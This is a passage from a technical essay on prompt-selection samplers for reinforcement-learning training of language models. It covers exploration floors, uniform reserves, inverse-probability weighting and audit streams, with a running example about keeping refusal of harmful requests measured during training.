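A prompt would rarely get that far, because z counts only groups the model generated, and skipping the prompt for an epoch leaves z unchanged. At a constant p_e of 50%, collecting ten silent groups takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 epochs on average. The more realistic danger is a fall in p_e itself, which can go from 50% to 5% in 45 training steps and affects every prompt with a silent record at once. GRESO keeps p_e from going below 5%, to "ensure a minimal level of exploration", but applies this minimum before the trainer raises p_e to the power z. At the minimum, a prompt with two silent groups has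 a 0.25% chance of being selected per epoch, and less than a 4% chance of returning within 15 epochs. With three silent groups, the chance per epoch is 0.0125%.

*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) points out that GRESO keeps treating a prompt the model has always failed as uninformative, at least until training on other prompts teaches the model to solve it. Even then, z stays the same until GRESO happens to select the prompt again. The same is true of a mastered prompt that the model has started to fail. The 200 harmful requests in the example pool would count as easy prompts, so they would share the smaller of the two allowances.

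Zheng and colleagues also tried setting the target share of silent groups to 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Average accuracy was 48.1%, 48.5%, 48.5% and 48.4%, respectively. The amount of exploration in GRESO therefore seems to have little effect on mathematics benchmarks, at least above its 5% minimum. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how the model performed on the prompts that the filter skipped most.

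Linear backoff, an alternative they rejected, gives a firmer guarantee. After k silent groups in a row, the trainer skips the prompt for exactly k epochs. A prompt that stays silent is sampled in epochs 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, reaching its tenth group in epoch 55 instead of epoch 1,023. They dropped the method because the share of silent groups rose and fell in waves and because changing the exploration rate did not affect prompts already on hold. It also violates positivity within an epoch, since a prompt on hold has zero probability of being selected. The prompt's next group will show how the model responds to it by then, but the trainer can't recover the gradient the prompt would have given while on hold.

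### Adding a floor

The repair takes one line of code. Replace the probability of keeping a prompt with

π = max(f, p_e^z)

where f is the exploration floor. If the trainer offers each prompt once per epoch and decides independently each time, the chance that a prompt at the floor is never drawn in T epochs is (1 − f)^T.

| Floor f | 5 epochs | 15 epochs | 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 74% | 55% |
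| 0.05 | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4% | 0.1% |

With a floor of 0.1, about a fifth of the prompts that stay at the floor for 15 epochs are never selected. To keep a prompt's chance of never being selected in T epochs to at most δ, the floor has to be at least 1 − δ^(1/T), which is about 0.18 for δ = 5% and T = 15.

Drawing a prompt may not reveal that the model has gotten worse at it. Suppose the model's success rate on a mastered prompt has slipped to 0.95. A group of eight responses then has a 34% chance of containing a failure, so with a floor of 0.1, the chance of drawing the prompt and seeing a failure is 3.4% per epoch. The chance of seeing no failure in 15 epochs is still 60%. If the success rate has fallen to 0.5, almost every group contains a failure, and the chance of seeing none in 15 epochs drops to about 21%, nearly all of which is the chance of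 never drawing the prompt.

In the pool of 10,000 prompts, a strict filter yields 5,000 groups per epoch, all from the high-scored half. A floor of 0.1 on the other half adds 500 groups, a 10% increase. If those prompts have a success rate of 0.95, about 168 of the 500 groups are informative, and the overall share of informative groups falls from 99% to 93%.

The floor can vary by prompt. A floor of f adds f groups per epoch for each prompt it covers, so a small set can have a high floor without adding many groups. Giving the 200 harmful requests a floor of 0.5 adds 100 groups per epoch, 2% of the strict filter's total, and cuts the chance of missing any given request over five epochs to 3%. The right level also depends on how much variance the weights may add, since a prompt drawn with probability 0.01 gets 100 times the weight of a prompt drawn every time.

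Two mistakes can lower a floor without anyone noticing. The first is to apply the floor before rescaling the probabilities to fit the batch, because rescaling can push some of them back below it. The second is to apply the floor only to candidates. If a random 23% of the pool become candidates at each step, as with the sizes in *LEEPS*, a floor of 0.1 among the candidates is a floor of 0.023 for the pool.

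An initial pass through the whole pool is also no substitute for a minimum selection probability. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) draws every prompt once over the first 136 steps, before its adaptive sampler takes over. This gives every prompt one measurement, but of the model as it was early in training.

### Floors for categories

A floor can also apply to a whole category, such as a subject, a difficulty level or a type of harmful request. The trainer then reserves a minimum share of each batch for the category instead of giving each prompt a minimum probability. This keeps the trainer measuring the category as a whole, but how often it selects a given prompt depends on the category's size. If the trainer reserves two places in every batch of 100, it selects each prompt about once in 100 steps in a category of 200 harmful requests, but about once in 2,500 steps in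 a category of 5,000 prompts.

How the trainer fills the reserved places matters more. In the earlier case, the model had mastered 200 of the 250 harmful requests. If the trainer fills the category's places with the highest-scored requests, it draws only from the other 50. The category then meets its floor in every batch, but the 200 mastered requests still have no chance of being selected. Drawing uniformly within the category or setting a second floor for each prompt fixes this.

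Floors can be equal across categories or proportional to their size. *PACE-MoE* (2026), which trains a model to locate findings in medical images, uses an equal floor in the last stage of training. Part of the sampling probability is uniform over seven domains, and the rest favors domains with low rewards. Earlier in training, domains are added in stages, and those not yet added have zero probability of being sampled for training. Separate probe rollouts still score these domains, and the scores determine when each one is added. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains an agent to operate software through its graphical interface, uses a proportional floor. A base share of each batch follows the mix of domains in the training data, and the remainder goes to domains where the agent is weak, with a cap on each. If the trainer can't reliably identify a weak domain, the remainder returns to the base share.

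A proportional floor is small for a small category. If half of each batch is sampled in proportion to category size, harmful requests that make up 2% of the pool are guaranteed only 1% of the batch. Safety prompts are often a small category, so a floor that is equal across categories, or one set by hand, is safer for them.

Categories can be too coarse or too fine. *FEAST* (2026), which schedules training across several capabilities, groups prompts into 64 units and records learning progress for each. The score was about the same with 128 units but lower with 32, probably because each unit then pooled prompts that behaved differently. At 1,024 rollouts per update, each unit gets an average of 16 rollouts with 64 units and eight with 128. Finer units therefore give more precise protection but leave less evidence about each one. McKenzie and colleagues avoid hand-made labels by clustering prompts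 by the model's internal representations. This gave rarer types of problem more exposure than ranking prompts by difficulty alone, though no sampling method was best on every benchmark.

### Softmax samplers

Some samplers have no explicit floor but give every category a positive probability through the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, use it in a method called SEC. Each category c has a score Q(c), starting at 0. After a step that includes prompts from c, the trainer updates the score to

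Q(c) ← α · r(c) + (1 − α) · Q(c)

where r(c) is the average absolute advantage over the category's rollouts and α is usually 0.5. For rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, this average is 2√(p(1 − p)) for a prompt with success probability p. It peaks at p = 0.5 and is zero for silent groups. The trainer then draws a category with probability proportional to e^(Q(c)/τ) and picks a prompt uniformly within it. The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favors high scores.

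SEC has a hidden floor, which one can calculate. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the average absolute advantage can't exceed 1, and every Q lies between 0 and 1. With N categories, the worst case is a category at 0 while all the others are at 1. Its probability is then

1 / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(1/τ))

For three of the settings that Chen and colleagues used, this gives:

| Training data | Categories | Temperature | Lowest possible probability |
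|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 3B model | 5 | 1.0 | 8.4% |
| Mathematics, 7B model | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Three kinds of puzzle, 3B model | 9 | 0.2 | 0.08% |

With batches of 256, even the last figure means about one prompt every five steps. That is enough to correct the category's score, because with α = 0.5 each new observation closes half the gap. But it does little for individual prompts, since a puzzle category stuck at the minimum would supply only about 155 of its 10,000 problems in a run of 720 steps.

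SEC generally helped the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues kept the hardest level of an arithmetic puzzle out of training, and the model scored 54% on that level with SEC, compared with 48% with uniform sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with SEC than with uniform sampling on the hardest level of two of the three puzzles. The reported 33% relative gain on the AIME 2024 contest, from 7.5% to 10%, amounts to less than one more problem solved out of 30.

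DUMP adds a bonus for neglected categories. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, score a category by its recent average absolute advantage plus

√(2 · log(n_total + 1) / (n + 1))

where n is the number of prompts drawn from the category and n_total the number drawn overall. The scores then go through a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, which is very sharp. Suppose there are 12 categories and the trainer has drawn 12,800 prompts. One category has supplied 100 of them, all silent, and the other 11 have supplied equal numbers and average 0.8. The silent category's probability is 0.064%, or one prompt in about 12 batches of 128. Without the bonus it would be 0.003%, one prompt in about 256 batches. The bonus helps a lot here, but it grows only with the logarithm of the total, and it sets no minimum that a builder could choose in advance.

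The estimate for such a category also relies on old data. DUMP averages the last 300 advantages, which come from about 19 prompts at 16 rollouts per prompt. If the category gets one prompt every 12 batches, the oldest of these advantages would date from more than 200 batches earlier.

In one DUMP experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing positivity by comparing the softmax with a greedy rule that always takes the highest-scored category. After 100 steps on logic puzzles, the greedy rule's average test rewards on the two hardest levels were −0.91 and −1.38, against −0.66 and −1.16 for the softmax, on a scale from −2 to 2. They attribute this to the greedy rule settling on one category early. *FEAST* also warns that greedy selection can deprive weak capabilities of fresh feedback.

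Some categories can still do worse when every category has a positive selection probability. In a mixture of 15 kinds of logic problem, DUMP scored higher than uniform sampling on nine, the same on two and lower on four. The 15 published scores average 0.90 under uniform sampling and 1.02 under DUMP, although the paper prints the second average as 1.17. Because an average can hide the categories that got worse, a builder should check each category's score.

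### Trading exploration against informative groups

Every place that a floor gives to a low-scored prompt is likely to produce a silent group. *LEEPS* manages this trade-off directly by setting a target for the share of informative groups and exploring as much as the target allows. It divides the candidates into two sets. The exploit set contains prompts whose latest group had mixed rewards, and the explore set contains prompts that are new or whose latest group was silent. If recent groups from these sets were informative at rates q_exploit and q_explore, and the target is τ, the share of the batch that goes to exploration is

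ρ = (q_exploit − τ) / (q_exploit − q_explore)

With a target of 0.9, q_exploit = 0.95 and q_explore = 0.5, exploration gets 11% of the batch. If q_exploit falls below 0.9, the formula gives a negative number, because even a batch without exploration would miss the target. *LEEPS* therefore keeps the exploration share ρ between 5% and 95%, so at least 13 places in a batch of 256 go to exploration.

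This is a floor for the explore set and not for the prompts in it. *LEEPS* fills the explore places with the highest-scored candidates, using the score

(1 − 2|a − 0.5|) / √(n + 1)

where n is how often the trainer has selected the prompt and a is the average success rate of up to 64 similar prompts, weighted by similarity. If the model solves all the similar prompts, a is 1 and the score is zero. A harmful request that the model refuses, surrounded by other harmful requests that it refuses, would thus rank at the very bottom and enter only if the trainer ran out of better candidates. The score also falls each time the trainer selects the prompt and doesn't recover with time.

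The ranking improves results. With the same number of rollouts, *LEEPS* averaged 39.2% on six mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The best competing method, DPS, scored 38.2% and 45.8%. When the experimenters filled the explore places at random, which would satisfy positivity within the explore set, the *LEEPS* averages dropped by about 1.7 points on both models, to 37.5% and 45.9%. These seem to be single runs judged at their best checkpoints, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

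A builder can combine ranking with random selection. Filling ten of the 13 explore places by score and three at random would keep most of the benefit of ranking and give every candidate in the explore set a known chance of selection. Targets from 0.8 to 0.95 all gave competitive results, which suggests that a team can explore more than it would with the default of 0.9.

### Recording the true inclusion probability

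Correct importance weights use the probability that a prompt enters the batch. In several common designs, this differs from the probability the sampler assigns to the prompt.

Sampling without replacement is the simplest case. Suppose the trainer draws two of three prompts without replacement, with selection probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the first draw. Doubling these gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but a probability can't exceed 1. The true inclusion probabilities are 0.92, 0.78 and 0.29, because removing a likely prompt in the first draw gives the others a better chance in the second. A trainer that used 0.2 for the last prompt would give it a weight of 5 instead of the correct 3.4.

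Thompson sampling, the method of random draws that MoPPS uses to pick prompts, has no simple formula for a prompt's selection probability, because that probability depends on every other prompt's distribution. The sampler of McKenzie and colleagues makes such draws repeatedly, going down a tree from broad types of problem to single prompts, and increases the uncertainty for prompts that have gone unsampled for a long time. The trainer can estimate a prompt's selection probability by holding the distributions fixed, repeating the selection many times without generating any rollouts, and counting how often the prompt comes up. But for a prompt with probability 0.001, an estimate within about 10% takes 100,000 repetitions. If the real draw selected a prompt that never came up in the simulation, that prompt would get an infinite weight. An explicit floor prevents this by giving every estimate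 a known lower bound.

Refilling a batch also makes a prompt's chance of being used depend on rewards, because under dynamic sampling the trainer draws more prompts when more of the earlier groups were uninformative. Suppose a batch needs 256 informative groups, and each round of 384 prompts produces 200. The trainer uses all 200 from the first round but only 56 from the second. McKenzie and colleagues report that DAPO's original code fills the batch in order of arrival and skips the surplus, which in an unbalanced pool can disproportionately remove rarer types of problem. They suggest this as a reason dynamic sampling had weak results on Chinese mathematics benchmarks, though they did not isolate the cause.

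GRESO's refilling changes a prompt's selection probability even before the rollouts. GRESO keeps drawing prompts until 384 have passed the filter. If half of them pass on average, it has to draw about 768. In a pool of 10,000, a prompt with a 10% chance of passing then has about a 0.8% chance of entering a given round, and this chance rises when the filter skips more of the other prompts.

The cleanest solution is to use a sampling method whose selection probabilities are known exactly. The trainer can compute π for every prompt, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each, and select each prompt whose number is below its π. The batch size then varies, with a standard deviation below 10 for an average of 100. If the batch size has to be fixed, the trainer can use systematic sampling, a method from survey statistics. The trainer shuffles the prompts, lays their probabilities end to end on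 a line of length B, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and selects the prompts at that point and at every one-unit step after it. This selects exactly B prompts, each with its own probability π.

Whatever the method, the trainer should record the following at each step:

- the inclusion probability of every prompt in the pool, computed before any rollout, with the floor already applied
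- the predictor's score for each prompt, the version of the predictor and the random seed
- which prompts the trainer selected for rollouts, and all their rewards, including those of silent groups
- which groups it then used in the update, and why it dropped the others

The inclusion probability refers to the third item, selection for rollouts. What happens after selection depends on rewards and needs to be recorded separately. Storing one probability for each of 10,000 prompts over 1,000 steps takes about 40 megabytes, which is very little compared with the rollouts.

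These records also provide a check on the sampler. The trainer should have selected about 5% of the cases with a logged probability close to 5%. For 100,000 cases at 0.1%, it should have selected about 100, give or take 10 or 20. If it selected 40, the logged probabilities are wrong, and so is every weight that depends on them. The lowest probability in the log should equal the floor. If it is zero, the program is removing prompts after applying the floor.

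## Reserving part of each batch for uniform sampling

A uniform reserve is a fixed share of each batch that the trainer fills by drawing prompts uniformly from the pool, regardless of the predictor's scores. The predictor selects the rest. The reserve is separate from the predictor's selection rule, whereas an exploration floor is part of that rule and a later filtering step can undo it.

*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter, HIVE, in which a floor can lose its effect this way. The first stage adapts GRESO's skipping rule and gives every prompt a minimum score of 0.01. The second stage computes prompt entropy, which measures how unpredictable the prompt's text is to the current model, and drops every candidate below the median. A prompt with very predictable text will rarely survive the second stage, whatever its first-stage score. Uniform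 draws added after both stages would still include such prompts.

### Why no weight exceeds 1/e

Suppose the trainer fills the batch with independent draws. Let s_i be the chance that the predictor's sampler picks prompt i on one draw, e the reserved share and N the number of prompts in the pool. The chance that a draw picks prompt i is then

q_i = (1 − e) · s_i + e/N

To estimate an average over the pool, the trainer gives each drawn prompt the importance weight w_i = (1/N)/q_i. Since s_i can't be negative, q_i is at least e/N, and so

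w_i ≤ (1/N) / (e/N) = 1/e

With a reserve of 10%, no weight exceeds 10, however wrong the predictor is.

The same step limits the noise. If y_i is the value of prompt i, the second moment of a weighted draw (its average square) is

Σ q_i · (w_i y_i)² = (1/N) Σ w_i y_i² ≤ (1/e) · (1/N) Σ y_i²

The equality holds because q_i · w_i = 1/N. The right-hand side is 1/e times the second moment under uniform sampling. For a gradient, the squared length of the vector replaces y_i². The variance is at most (σ² + (1 − e)μ²)/e, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance under uniform sampling.

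Suppose the predictor draws uniformly from the high-scored half of the 10,000-prompt pool and never from the low-scored half. With a reserve of 10%, a batch of 100 contains on average 95 high-scored prompts, each with a weight of 0.53, and five low-scored prompts, each with a weight of 10. Each half then has half of the total weight, which matches its share of the pool.

Without importance weights, reserving a fraction e of each batch for uniform sampling removes only that fraction of the bias. The expected batch average is (1 − e) times the average for the prompts the predictor selects plus e times the pool's average. If the high-scored half has a pass rate of 50% and the whole pool 72.5%, a 10% reserve raises the expected unweighted average only from 50% to 52.3%.

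Many trainers select distinct prompts instead of making independent draws. If the predictor selects prompt i with probability a_i, and the reserve separately includes it with probability eB/N in a batch of about B, the prompt enters with probability

1 − (1 − a_i)(1 − eB/N)

This is never less than eB/N, so the limit of 1/e still holds, even for a rule that always takes the highest-scored prompts.

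*Where Groups Split* (2026) uses such a mixture to select training prompts because its scores are so skewed that sampling in proportion to them would concentrate on a few prompts. Its λ is the share sampled by score, so the uniform reserve is 1 − λ. In the older statistical literature, λ often means the reserve itself, so copying a setting from one convention to the other could reserve 90% instead of 10%.

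### Defensive importance sampling

The idea comes from simulation. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) describes an electric utility deciding how much oil to store for the winter. Shortages were very costly but occurred in only about 0.3% of simulated winters, so Hesterberg simulated conditions that led to shortages more often and corrected the results with weights. This made estimates of shortage costs far more precise, but it could ruin estimates of ordinary quantities, such as the average cost of storage. To prevent this, he drew a fixed share of the simulated winters from the original distribution. He called the result a defensive mixture and proved the 1/e limit on its weights.

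A smaller example in the same paper shows how much protection a modest share gives. It uses 40 draws to estimate the mean of a standard normal variable and its 1% chance of exceeding 2.326. The alternative sampler draws from a normal distribution centered on 2.326.

| Share from the original distribution | Squared error, 1% chance | Squared error, mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.475 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.031 |
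| 10% | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| 0% | 0.068 | 16.4 |

The errors for the 1% chance are in squared percentage points. With a 10% share, the estimate of the rare event is almost as good as with none, and the error in the mean is about 170 times smaller. Hesterberg generally used shares between 10% and 50%, with larger shares for problems where one sample was used for many estimates. Prompt filtering is one of these, because the same rollouts are used to compute the gradient, report pass rates and train the predictor.

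Defensive sampling limits the harm from a bad alternative sampler but can lose the benefit of a good one. Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, addressed this by adding control variates, which are quantities with known averages that the analyst uses to cancel part of the noise. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, state that with the best coefficients, the variance is never higher than if the analyst had kept only the draws from the best single component. For a batch with a reserve, the estimate is therefore at least as precise as the plain average of the uniform draws.

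### Weighting by the whole mixture

Weighting each draw by the component that produced it gives a biased estimate if the predictor never picks low-scored prompts. Under this scheme, a uniform draw gets a weight of 1, and a draw from the predictor gets (1/N)/s_i. In the example, the expected estimate of the pass rate would be 30% instead of 72.5%, because the nine-tenths of draws that come from the predictor contribute nothing for half of the pool.

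If the predictor picks low-scored prompts rarely, the estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose 1% of the predictor's draws come from the low-scored half. A low-scored prompt then gets a weight of 50 if the predictor drew it and 1 if the reserve did. Yet the prompt and its rollouts are the same in both cases, so the difference is pure noise. The whole-mixture weight (1/N)/q_i removes it by averaging. A low-scored prompt in the batch has a 15% chance of having come from the predictor and an 85% chance of having come from the reserve, and

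0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 1 ≈ 8.5

which is the whole-mixture weight. Replacing a random weight with its average for that prompt leaves the expected estimate unchanged and can only lower the variance. For a pass rate estimated from 100 draws with one rollout each, the standard error falls from 46 points to 19.

Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling*, prove this ordering for mixtures with equal shares, and the averaging argument extends it to unequal ones. According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), the two kinds of weight give the same variance only if all the components are identical. Computer graphics researchers derived the same weights in a different way. *Multiple Importance Sampling*, a chapter of Eric Veach's 1997 thesis, combines samples from several ways of tracing light. The thesis's preferred formula is the balance heuristic, which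 He and Owen show equals whole-mixture weighting with a fixed number of draws per component.

Fixing the number of uniform draws in each batch also helps. For a batch of 100 with a 10% reserve, the trainer should take exactly ten uniform draws, rather than giving each place a 10% chance of being drawn uniformly. Hesterberg recommends fixed counts with weights computed from the whole mixture, as does *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025). He and Owen note that fixing the counts cannot raise the variance.

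### Training on the reserve or auditing with it

The trainer can use the reserve as training data, with the importance weight of every prompt in the batch computed from the whole mixture. It can also use the reserve as an audit stream, a separate set of uniform draws that it averages without weights. The table compares how well each use estimates the pool's pass rate from one batch of 100 prompts, with the filter that never picks low-scored prompts, a 10% reserve and one rollout per prompt. The standard errors are rough because they come from large-sample formulas and the batch is small.

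| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Ten audit draws, plain average | 14 points |
| All 100 draws, weighted, divided by 100 | 21 points |
| All 100 draws, weighted, divided by the sum of the weights | 7.5 points |
| All 100 draws, weighted, corrected by regression on the weights | 5.5 points |
| 100 uniform draws, no filter | 4.5 points |

The simplest weighted estimate uses ten times as many draws as the audit and is still less precise. It depends on how many low-scored prompts happen to enter the batch, since each can add as much as 0.1 to the estimated pass rate. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels most of this noise but introduces a small bias. The regression estimate, which Hesterberg prefers for most problems, amounts to Owen and Zhou's method when there are only two components. It looks better in this example than it generally would, because the weights take only two values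 and a straight line fits them perfectly.

The audit stream's average stays correct even if the predictor's code has a bug, because it requires only that each draw was uniform. The table leaves out this advantage over whole-mixture weights, which are only as accurate as the recorded s_i. For a sampler like MoPPS, s_i is itself an estimate.

A trainer can use the same rollouts for auditing and training. It marks each draw as uniform or predicted and computes the audit statistics from the uniform draws alone, before discarding any silent groups. It then passes the whole batch to the optimizer with mixture weights. If the predictor also picks a prompt that the reserve drew, the audit should count only the uniform draw.

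### What an audit stream measures

The first use of the uniform draws is to get an unbiased estimate of the pool's pass rate. If each draw is one rollout on a fresh random prompt, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pool's pass rate and n is the number of draws. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where getting it down to two percentage points takes about 2,400 draws.

With groups of eight, the number of groups needed depends on how much prompts differ in difficulty. Eight rollouts on one prompt share its difficulty, so they carry less information about the pool than eight rollouts on different prompts. Matching the precision of 2,400 single rollouts would take 300 groups if every prompt had the same pass rate, and 2,400 groups if the model always solved half the prompts and always failed the rest. The example pool needs about 665.

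The audit also measures how often the predictor is wrong about the prompts it rejects. For each uniformly drawn prompt, the trainer records whether the predictor would have skipped it, then generates the group anyway. Ten audit groups per step include about five that the filter would have skipped, or 500 in 100 steps. If the skipped prompts have a success rate of 0.95, about 34% of those groups are informative, with a margin of error of four percentage points. In the same pool, the filter would miss 25% of all informative groups. A report on a filter should include both percentages, since a filter that skips few prompts can have a high error rate among them and still lose few informative groups.

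A log of selected prompts can't supply these numbers. Sha and colleagues used reference pass rates to identify 76 prompts in their pool of 250 that each had more than an 80% chance of producing an informative group. ThinkPrior's initial estimates placed 21 of these near the bottom of the ranking. By step 30 the selector had selected 69 of the 76. The log doesn't show whether the selector was about to choose any of the other seven or would have kept excluding them.

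HIVE's prompt entropy provides current information about a prompt with less computation. It needs no rollouts and takes 0.82 seconds per step, under 0.4% of the total time. It is also a useful signal, since average accuracy fell from 48.8% to between 43.6% and 45.1% when Wu and colleagues replaced it with simpler measures such as prompt length. But it measures the model's uncertainty about the prompt, not the reward, so the model could start complying with a harmful request while the request's entropy barely changed. Checking whether low entropy means an uninformative group requires rollouts on the rejected prompts, so the audit is still needed.

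### Retraining the predictor

Audit groups are also labeled examples for the predictor, drawn uniformly from the whole pool. The trainer should save the predictor's score before generating each group, use the result to test that score, and only then add the result to the training data. This order allows every group to be used for both testing and training without testing the predictor on results it has already been trained on.

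How much the reserve helps depends on the kind of predictor. A model shared across prompts can learn from 500 rejected prompts that the whole category has changed, but a predictor that keeps a separate record for each prompt corrects only the prompts that the reserve happens to draw. With ten uniform draws per step from 10,000 prompts, each prompt comes up once every 1,000 steps on average, and about 37% of prompts never come up in a run of that length. The reserve therefore reveals this kind of predictor's error rate long before it corrects the individual scores.

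Targeted exploration, as in *LEEPS*, can fix scores faster, and a builder may well prefer to use most of the exploration budget for it. But targeted draws can't replace an audit, because the score that selects them also determines which mistakes they can uncover.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

Even when a log covers every prompt, its average rewards can be biased if past rewards determined how often the trainer sampled each prompt. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that when a procedure samples more from options that have done well so far, the plain average for every option is at or below its true mean in expectation. An option with a lucky start gets more samples, which pull its average back toward the true mean, but one with an unlucky start gets few further samples, so its average stays too low.

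In the smallest case, the procedure samples two options once each and takes a third sample from whichever did better, with ties going to the first. If both options succeed half the time, the expected average for each is 43.75% rather than 50%. Adding random exploration doesn't remove this bias, because the theorem also covers a rule that picks the best option most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise, which is a greedy predictor with a uniform reserve.

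A prompt filter can bias the averages in a different direction. The theorem assumes that a higher average never makes an option less likely to be selected, and a filter that aims for a success rate of 0.5 breaks this assumption. Such a filter tends to stop sampling prompts with records at either extreme, so those records stay fixed. Suppose each prompt gets one group of eight answers, and a second group only if the first has both correct and incorrect answers. A prompt with a success rate of 0.95 has a 66% chance of eight correct answers in the first group, which fixes its record at 100%. Averaged over many such prompts, the recorded failure rate is 3.3%, while the true rate is 5%. Easy prompts therefore look easier than they are, and by symmetry hard prompts look harder.

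Inverse-probability weights correct the bias but don't make the usual confidence intervals reliable. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulate an experiment with two identical options. Samples are split equally in the first half, then 90% go to whichever option looked better. In the second half, samples of the favored option have weights of 1/0.9 and samples of the other have weights of 1/0.1, so the variance of an option's weighted estimate is nearly four times as high if it happened to look worse at the midpoint than if it looked better. The estimate's overall distribution is therefore a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, which doesn't approach the normal curve that an ordinary 95% interval assumes, however long the experiment runs.

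A floor doesn't fix this problem, since no probability in this example falls below 10%. Hadad and colleagues multiply each term by a further weight that evens out the variance over time. In the simplest version, that weight is proportional to the square root of the selection probability. In their simulations, the resulting intervals had roughly correct coverage, while intervals around the plain average contained the true value far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly so. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides intervals for experiments in which the choice also depends on the features of each case. These intervals also require that exploration never stop entirely.

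Applying these methods to a training log would be risky because Hadad and colleagues assume that each option's outcomes follow the same distribution throughout the experiment, and a model in training changes at every step. A uniform stream avoids most of this difficulty. Past rewards may have shaped the current model, but they do not affect which prompts the next audit draws, and every draw has the same weight. For the model at a given step, the trainer can use the ordinary interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 · s/√n, where n is the number of groups and s is the standard deviation of their pass rates. Using the number of rollouts for n would be wrong because rollouts on the same prompt are not independent draws from the pool. Nie and colleagues consider a similar remedy, an independent held-out sample, alongside a more complicated statistical correction.

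### Pooling audits across steps

Ten groups are too few for a useful interval, so a team will want to combine groups from many steps. The combined average is an unbiased estimate of the average pass rate across all the model versions in that window, rather than the current model's pass rate. Suppose the pool's pass rate rises steadily from 70% to 75% over 200 steps. The 2,000 audit groups average about 72.5%, with a margin of 1.2 points, so the interval contains the window's average but excludes the current rate of 75%.

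A shorter window lags less but is noisier. With m groups per step, a window of W steps and a pass rate that changes by d per step, the average lags by about dW/2 and has a standard error of σ/√(mW), where σ² is the variance of a group's pass rate. The sum of the squared lag and the squared standard error is smallest at

W = (2σ² / (m d²))^(1/3)

In the example, this is about 60 steps, with a lag of 0.75 points and a standard error of 1.1. The formula assumes steady change. A sudden drop in refusals would take most of a window to show fully in the average, so the team should also plot the audit results in shorter blocks.

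The alternative is to pause training and measure a single version of the model. A batch of 100 groups of eight takes 800 rollouts, so running a saved copy once on each of 2,400 prompts takes as much generation as three training steps. Doing this every 100 steps adds 3% to the rollouts and gives that version's pass rate to within two percentage points. But one rollout per prompt can't show whether a group would have been informative, and it provides no GRPO gradient, so the running reserve is still needed.

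### Signs that a reserve is too small

The clearest sign that the reserve is too small is that records are often wrong when a prompt returns. The average gap between uniform draws of the same prompt is N/(eB) steps, so doubling the reserve would halve it. For the example pool, with a 10% reserve and batches of 100, the gap is 1,000 steps. Wu and colleagues sorted prompts by gradient size and found that a large fraction had changed class between steps 500 and 1,000. If prompts in the example pool changed that fast, many records would be out of date before the reserve sampled those prompts again.

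The estimated error rate among skipped prompts can also be too imprecise to show whether the predictor has improved since the last retraining. With a 1% reserve, 100 steps yield about 50 audit groups on prompts the filter would skip, so the estimated error rate of 34% has a margin of error of 13 points. If the error rate is measured precisely but stays high after several retrainings, the reserve may be supplying too few labels, or the predictor may lack the information it needs. Retraining on a temporarily larger reserve would help show which is the cause.

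The weights give a third warning. Hesterberg recommends checking that the average weight is close to 1, that the effective sample size is reasonably large, and that a few draws don't dominate the estimated variance. With a 1% reserve in the example, each batch contains one uniform draw. In half of all batches, that draw is a high-scored prompt, so the batch has no low-scored prompts and the average weight is 0.5. In the other half, the draw is a low-scored prompt with a weight of 100, which accounts for two-thirds of the batch's total weight.

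Ten uniform draws per step include one of the 200 mastered harmful requests only about once in five steps, so a small category like this may still need its own audit stream.

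## Weighting selected prompts by inverse probability

Once a floor or a uniform reserve gives every prompt a known, positive inclusion probability, the trainer can correct for unequal selection by dividing each selected prompt's value by that probability. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. For a pool of N prompts, where prompt i has value y_i and inclusion probability π_i, the estimate of the pool average is

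(1/N) · Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the selected prompts

*Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) interprets the weight 1/π_i as the number of population members that sampled member i represents, so a prompt selected with probability 0.1 represents ten prompts.

The earlier proof of unbiasedness also applies here, because prompt i is selected with probability π_i and then contributes y_i/π_i, which averages to y_i. The proof requires that a prompt's value not depend on which other prompts the trainer selected, but it doesn't require independent selections, a fixed batch size or an accurate predictor.

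In the pool of 10,000 prompts, suppose again that the filter keeps all of the high-scored half, which has a pass rate of 50%, and keeps each prompt in the low-scored half, which has a pass rate of 95%, with probability 0.1. One pass yields 5,000 high-scored prompts and about 500 low-scored ones. Their unweighted average is 54%. With weights of 1 and 10, the estimate is

(5,000 × 0.5 × 1 + 500 × 0.95 × 10) / 10,000 = 72.5%

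which is the true pass rate.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The number of low-scored prompts varies from one pass to the next, with a standard deviation of about 21. If 521 enter instead of 500, the estimate rises to 74.5%. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) points out that the estimator varies even when all the values are equal. If the model solved every prompt in the pool, a pass with 521 low-scored prompts would give an estimated pass rate of 102.1%.

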